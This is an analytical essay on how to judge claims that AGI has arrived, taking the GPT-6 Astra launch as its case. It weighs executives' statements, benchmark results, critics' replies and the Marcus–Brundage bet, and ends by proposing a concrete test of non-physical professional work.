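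In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the word "AGI" makes people think they agree when they don't, and makes choices about values look purely technical. They say it also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for, because something "general" will supposedly do everything. Instead of AGI, they would prefer multiple specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people.

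An operational definition answers some of this, because two people who have accepted the same 240 projects and pass mark do agree on the test. But the definition still isn't neutral, since someone decided that design work would count and looking after children would not. Aguilera Briones accepts that more evidence about AI won't settle such choices, and argues that this is why institutions need a procedure for making them. A court can't decide whether a contract's AGI clause applies, and a regulator can't decide whether a legal duty has begun, until someone has defined AGI for that clause or law.

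Many useful lines are arbitrary in the same way. An election needs a rule about who can vote, even though nobody becomes an adult overnight on their eighteenth birthday. A contract, a law or a forecast does need a line, but it doesn't have to be AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI eventually replaced most of the AGI conditions in their contract with calendar dates. A law about dangerous biological knowledge would work better with a threshold for that knowledge alone, since a narrow system could be dangerous long before a general one existed. Forecasters have even less need for a single line, because they can estimate when AI will reach 50%, 75% and 90% on the same test and let readers choose the level that matters to them.

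## Judging a claim: the case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived." Neither said what result would have proved him wrong, so anyone judging the claim must first work out what it was.

### What the executives said

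Brockman was less definite than the headlines. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," and reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) quotes a stronger remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there." (The AGI Society traces this sentence to an interview with the newsletter Stratechery, but it doesn't appear there.) According to an account reprinted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), when someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

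He explained his thinking further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. He says OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but it has turned out to be "this blurry thing." He now expects Astra, the model before it or the one after it to "cross most people's AGI threshold." This is a prediction about public opinion, so a pollster could check it without running Astra.

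Brockman comes closest to a definition when the interviewer suggests that AGI might mean learning continuously. He cares whether a system can "learn from you" and adapt to your needs, but doesn't mind whether it keeps what it learns in its weights or in written notes. He doesn't say how much a system has to learn or how long it has to remember what it learned.

Huang had already announced AGI once. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him whether AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. The test was odd, but it included a number. His September post gave no test. Fortune (2026) reports that he mentioned Astra's training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000. The two announcements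 give different dates for the arrival of AGI, so they can't both be right unless Huang changed his definition in between.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed the term "AGI." He discussed it before the launch in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as calling it an "irrelevant marketing term." Yet Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview for important customers, he predicted that Astra would invent things that mattered and called this "a very AGI-like thing."

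Reporters filled in the missing definition in different ways. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connected Brockman's remark to the OpenAI Charter's phrase "most economically valuable work." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) used another OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans." A system without a robot body might be smarter than humans but unable to do most of their jobs, so it could meet the second definition and not the first.

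### The six facts

Neither Brockman nor Huang gave the six facts needed to assess his claim, but OpenAI and independent testers have published enough to fill in parts of the table.

| Fact | What is public about Astra | Missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Operational definition | OpenAI has used at least two definitions of AGI, neither with a test attached | Missing |
| Task set | A list of benchmarks, without the larger population of tasks they represent | Missing |
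| Human percentile | Fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels in the ARC-AGI-3 games | Missing outside these games |
| Tools | ARC-AGI-3 scores with two different harnesses | Missing for the claim as a whole |
| Costs | $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, plus the cost of the ARC-AGI-3 runs | Partly missing, with no cost per accepted piece of ordinary work |
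| Intervention rate | OpenAI describes the oversight needed for some work as minimal | Missing |

Brockman had the right idea about costs when he argued, as TechRepublic reports, that customers should ignore the price of a token and look at "the price per task." OpenAI says that Astra completes programming tasks for about 57% less than its predecessor. That figure is useful to a customer deciding whether to upgrade, but a claim of AGI needs a comparison with what a person would charge for the same task.

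The human comparison is also easy to misread. TechRepublic compares Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 48% for the average human tester. That average doesn't show what share of the testers Astra outscored, and a person's score on these games is weak evidence of how well that person writes a contract or comforts a child. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of the published scores after the launch, so any citation of them should include a date.

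### How researchers responded

The ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark Brockman had promoted, called Astra a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI."

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over more than seventy years, and found that none is generally accepted. Astra's scores ranged from 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, to 41.4% on AutomationBench. The Society had no Astra results for some older proposals. Its entries for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a program can create something its designers can't account for, list only evidence from earlier GPT models.

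The Society makes a related point about the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced that AI had solved it. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it. Results from older GPT models are a somewhat better guide to Astra's abilities, since a new model usually keeps most of its predecessor's abilities, though only a test of Astra could confirm that it did.

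Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him complaining of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat." Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra's high scores show only that it does well on those benchmarks. She asked which humans it was supposed to be smarter than, at what, and using which tools, questions that three of the six facts would answer.

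Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first criticism is close to praise, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at the level of an expert in his field, and most definitions of AGI require less.

### Astra under each kind of standard

Astra is not AGI if the test is paid work. Its work was at least as good as the freelancer's on only 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and it didn't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Both tests cover only work on a computer, but the Charter's definition doesn't exclude physical work. Adding jobs like bricklaying or nursing can only make the result worse for a model without a body.

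TechRepublic points out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own test of paid work, out of the launch. The omission isn't evidence that Astra did badly, though it looks suspicious. GPT-5.2 had already matched or beaten professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks, and Astra would probably have done better, but its score would have covered only well-specified office tasks. A test on a representative sample of all paid work would settle the claim. The verdict would become yes if Astra did at least as well as professionals on more than half of that sample.

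Definitions based on human abilities don't yet give a verdict on Astra. Nobody seems to have published its score on the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues, or its cognitive profile alongside results from people. Under the ten-domain definition, one clear failure would show that Astra isn't AGI, because only full marks count. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails. He didn't name one, and a single failure wouldn't rule out AGI under a definition that requires only *most* human abilities.

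The deciding test would be to give all ten sets of tasks to Astra and to a large sample of adults. It should include a memory test that lasts for weeks.

Under a definition based on learning, Astra passes on unfamiliar games, but that isn't enough to judge whether it is AGI. ARC Prize's definition covers *any* skill a human can acquire, and nobody has measured how quickly Astra learns a trade or what it remembers a month later. The answer also depends on whether training counts as practice. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to devour the entire internet. Astra learns far less efficiently than a person if everything it read in training counts, since a person reads only a tiny fraction as much, but more efficiently than most people if the count starts when it first sees a game. ARC Prize counts only the moves in the game, which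 makes sense for an employer, who doesn't care how much a new worker read at school.

Brockman told Stratechery that several of the detailed instructions OpenAI wrote to teach its models how the company does things now make Astra perform worse. He takes this as a sign that Astra generalizes better than the instructions allowed for. But the instructions may have been out of date, and either way, this doesn't show whether Astra remembers what a colleague taught it days earlier. To settle both questions, testers would have to compare Astra with people on unfamiliar tasks and retest them all a month later.

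Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November, changes any of these verdicts. Fable 5.2 came closest to changing one, scoring 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, about twice GPT-6 Astra's rate. At this pace the verdict on remote freelance work could soon be yes, but neither model met Epoch's employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra answers the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam so consistently that the trivial failures Walsh describes might be harder to find, but the exam covers only some human abilities. Its perfect score on the ARC games is barely higher than GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%.

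### The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet

The AGI Society's comparison includes a test that Marcus raised in his answer to Huang. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Miles Brundage, sets out the test as a bet they made in December 2024. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus bet against it. They agree that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

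A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide. One system doesn't have to do everything, but ten completely separate ones won't count. Adapting a system to a task may take roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

| Task, in short | Closest evidence about Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | No direct test reported |
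| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | No direct test reported |
| Write obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, with nothing made up | No direct test reported |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Learned unfamiliar grid games in one session |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Formatted a legal contract in a demonstration |
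| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert | Built a 3D game in a demonstration |
| Write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | No direct test reported |
| Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar | No direct test reported |
| Make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize | Helped improve a result on gaps between prime numbers |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Did so with the Navier–Stokes proof |

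This is far from eight passes. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion, quotes Marcus's reaction to Astra, in which he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The Navier–Stokes proof may have changed that, because solving the problem might well count as the great discovery. The judges could then credit it to AI in the bet, which allows more than one system, although it would not count toward a claim about Astra. The proof doesn't satisfy the last task, because a later clarification suggests testing an AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all of them.

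Forrester, a research and consulting firm, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The threshold of eight tasks supports this objection. The last four tasks are at the limit of what the best people can do, and a system that managed all the others would still need two of them, which hardly any human could do. A pass would therefore be convincing, but a failure wouldn't show that a system is less general than a person. The bet does have a threshold, a deadline, judges and a cost limit, all agreed in advance, which is much more than Brockman or Huang offered.

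### The strongest case for yes

The best-known recent argument that AI is already generally intelligent appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. It is a comment by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. According to their critics, they use a behavioral definition, under which a system is generally intelligent if it performs well enough across a broad range of human tasks, however it works inside, and passing the Turing test is evidence of such performance.

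By this definition, the case for Astra is strong. According to Axios, OpenAI says Astra can draft a tax return, lay out a circuit board and build a city scene in a game engine. Astra also solves nearly all the problems in a very hard math test and learns new games in fewer moves than most people. No single person can do all of this. Astra has gaps, but so does everyone, and we still consider a person who can't read a map generally intelligent.

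To predict the next word in any text, a model has to learn a great deal about the world, so Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google suspects that language is "AGI-complete," meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who have lost it can still play chess, but he told Musser that language models have no such clean division.

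Anyone who accepts these arguments should say that Astra is AGI but that AGI arrived before it. February's systems already qualified under the definition in *Nature*, and Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models did too. The strongest case for calling Astra AGI therefore contradicts Huang's announcement about when AGI arrived.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the *Nature* comment mistakes good test results for intelligence. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs that contain people, even photographs they have never seen, without being able to reason about people. In an experiment on rating the reliability of news outlets, language models often gave the same ratings as human judges but used different criteria. When there was little evidence, people often withheld judgment, while the models stayed confident.

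This is a good reason to distrust a test that looks only at the final ratings. It is a weaker objection to behavioral definitions in general, because a tester can add cases where the right answer is "I don't know" and count overconfidence as a failure.

Their appeal to history is less persuasive. They treat economic definitions as a recent weakening of the term, but Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about replacing people at work. Their evidence from mathematics is also dated. They dismiss AI's solutions to some open problems as mostly fast recombination of existing techniques, but that is much harder to say about Navier–Stokes.

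Forrester also says yes, but unlike Brockman and Huang, it had published its criteria a year earlier. It defines AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools. But its first stage, "competent AGI," only requires a system to work within one domain under close supervision, so a system could reach it without being autonomous or general. Forrester puts Astra "just barely" over the threshold on two of the three criteria and calls collaboration the weak one. Someone who applied the original definition strictly could use the same evidence to answer no.

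### Who wrote the definition and who gains from it

Choosing between these definitions partly means deciding whom to trust with the choice. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure called the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI). The user first scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. The user then audits the people behind the definition by asking who wrote it, who has a material interest in it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise it.

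The September claims do badly in this audit. OpenAI wrote both definitions that reporters used, and it sells Astra. Nvidia sells the chips, and Fortune notes that the stock commentator Jim Cramer thought Nvidia was benefiting from the release. Nobody certifies claims of AGI. The expert panel in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft apparently lost its role when the companies dropped the AGI clause, and Brockman left readers to judge for themselves.

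Outside verification was partial. ARC Prize ran its own tests, but OpenAI reported many of the other scores itself, and at first only a limited group of organizations could use the model. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had early access but skeptics did not. A company that hasn't committed to a definition can also revise it without telling anyone.

The same questions apply to the critics. ARC Prize's work depends on people believing there is still a gap to measure, Forrester sells advice about what AGI means for business, and Marcus stands to win a bet. Such an interest is a reason to let someone else certify the result, though Aguilera Briones doesn't think it makes a definition false.

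Aguilera Briones is most concerned with countries and public bodies that use definitions written elsewhere. If a government copied "AGI" into a law without a procedure of its own, an American company could in effect decide when the law applied. The paper uses "definitional sovereignty" to mean the ability to contest, certify and revise such borrowed terms.

The numerical scores deserve less weight than the audit. Two careful readers could easily score the same definition differently, but they are much less likely to disagree about who wrote it or who sells the product. Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and acknowledges in the paper that other people still need to apply the method and check whether their scores agree.

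### A claim about Astra that could be tested

ARC Prize's tests already support a narrow claim: with retained reasoning and compaction, Astra learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person who finishes them. A claim about general ability needs a much wider set of tasks. This version stays close to the Charter but leaves out physical work, and says so:

The claim to test is that GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI sold it in September 2026, does non-physical work at least as well as a typical experienced professional. Independent testers divide the non-physical paid work that Americans did in 2025 into ten groups with equal total hours. They draw 50 tasks at random from each group and keep them private. Astra gets one attempt at each task, with settings and office software that any customer can buy, and no human help after the client's instructions. Five professionals with at least five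 years' experience also do each task, with the same instructions and software. Three other professionals, who don't know whose work is whose, rank the results. The claim is true if Astra's work is at least as good as the middle-ranked professional's on at least 275 of the 500 tasks, including at least 15 in every group, and its cost per accepted result, including failures and checking, is no higher than the professionals' at September 2026 prices.

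The pass mark is a little above half so that a system is unlikely to pass by luck. A system whose true success rate was exactly 50% would reach 275 only about once in 70 tries. The minimum of 15 in each group prevents Astra from passing if it is very bad at one kind of work.

If the tasks took seven hours each, as in GDPval, the professionals would work for 17,500 hours. Paying them $50 an hour would cost $875,000, not counting the cost of judging the results. That is a lot for a benchmark, but not for a company that trains a model on more than 100,000 chips. Astra's results on freelance projects and at Epoch suggest that it would fail the test, while the GDPval scores of earlier models suggest that it might pass.
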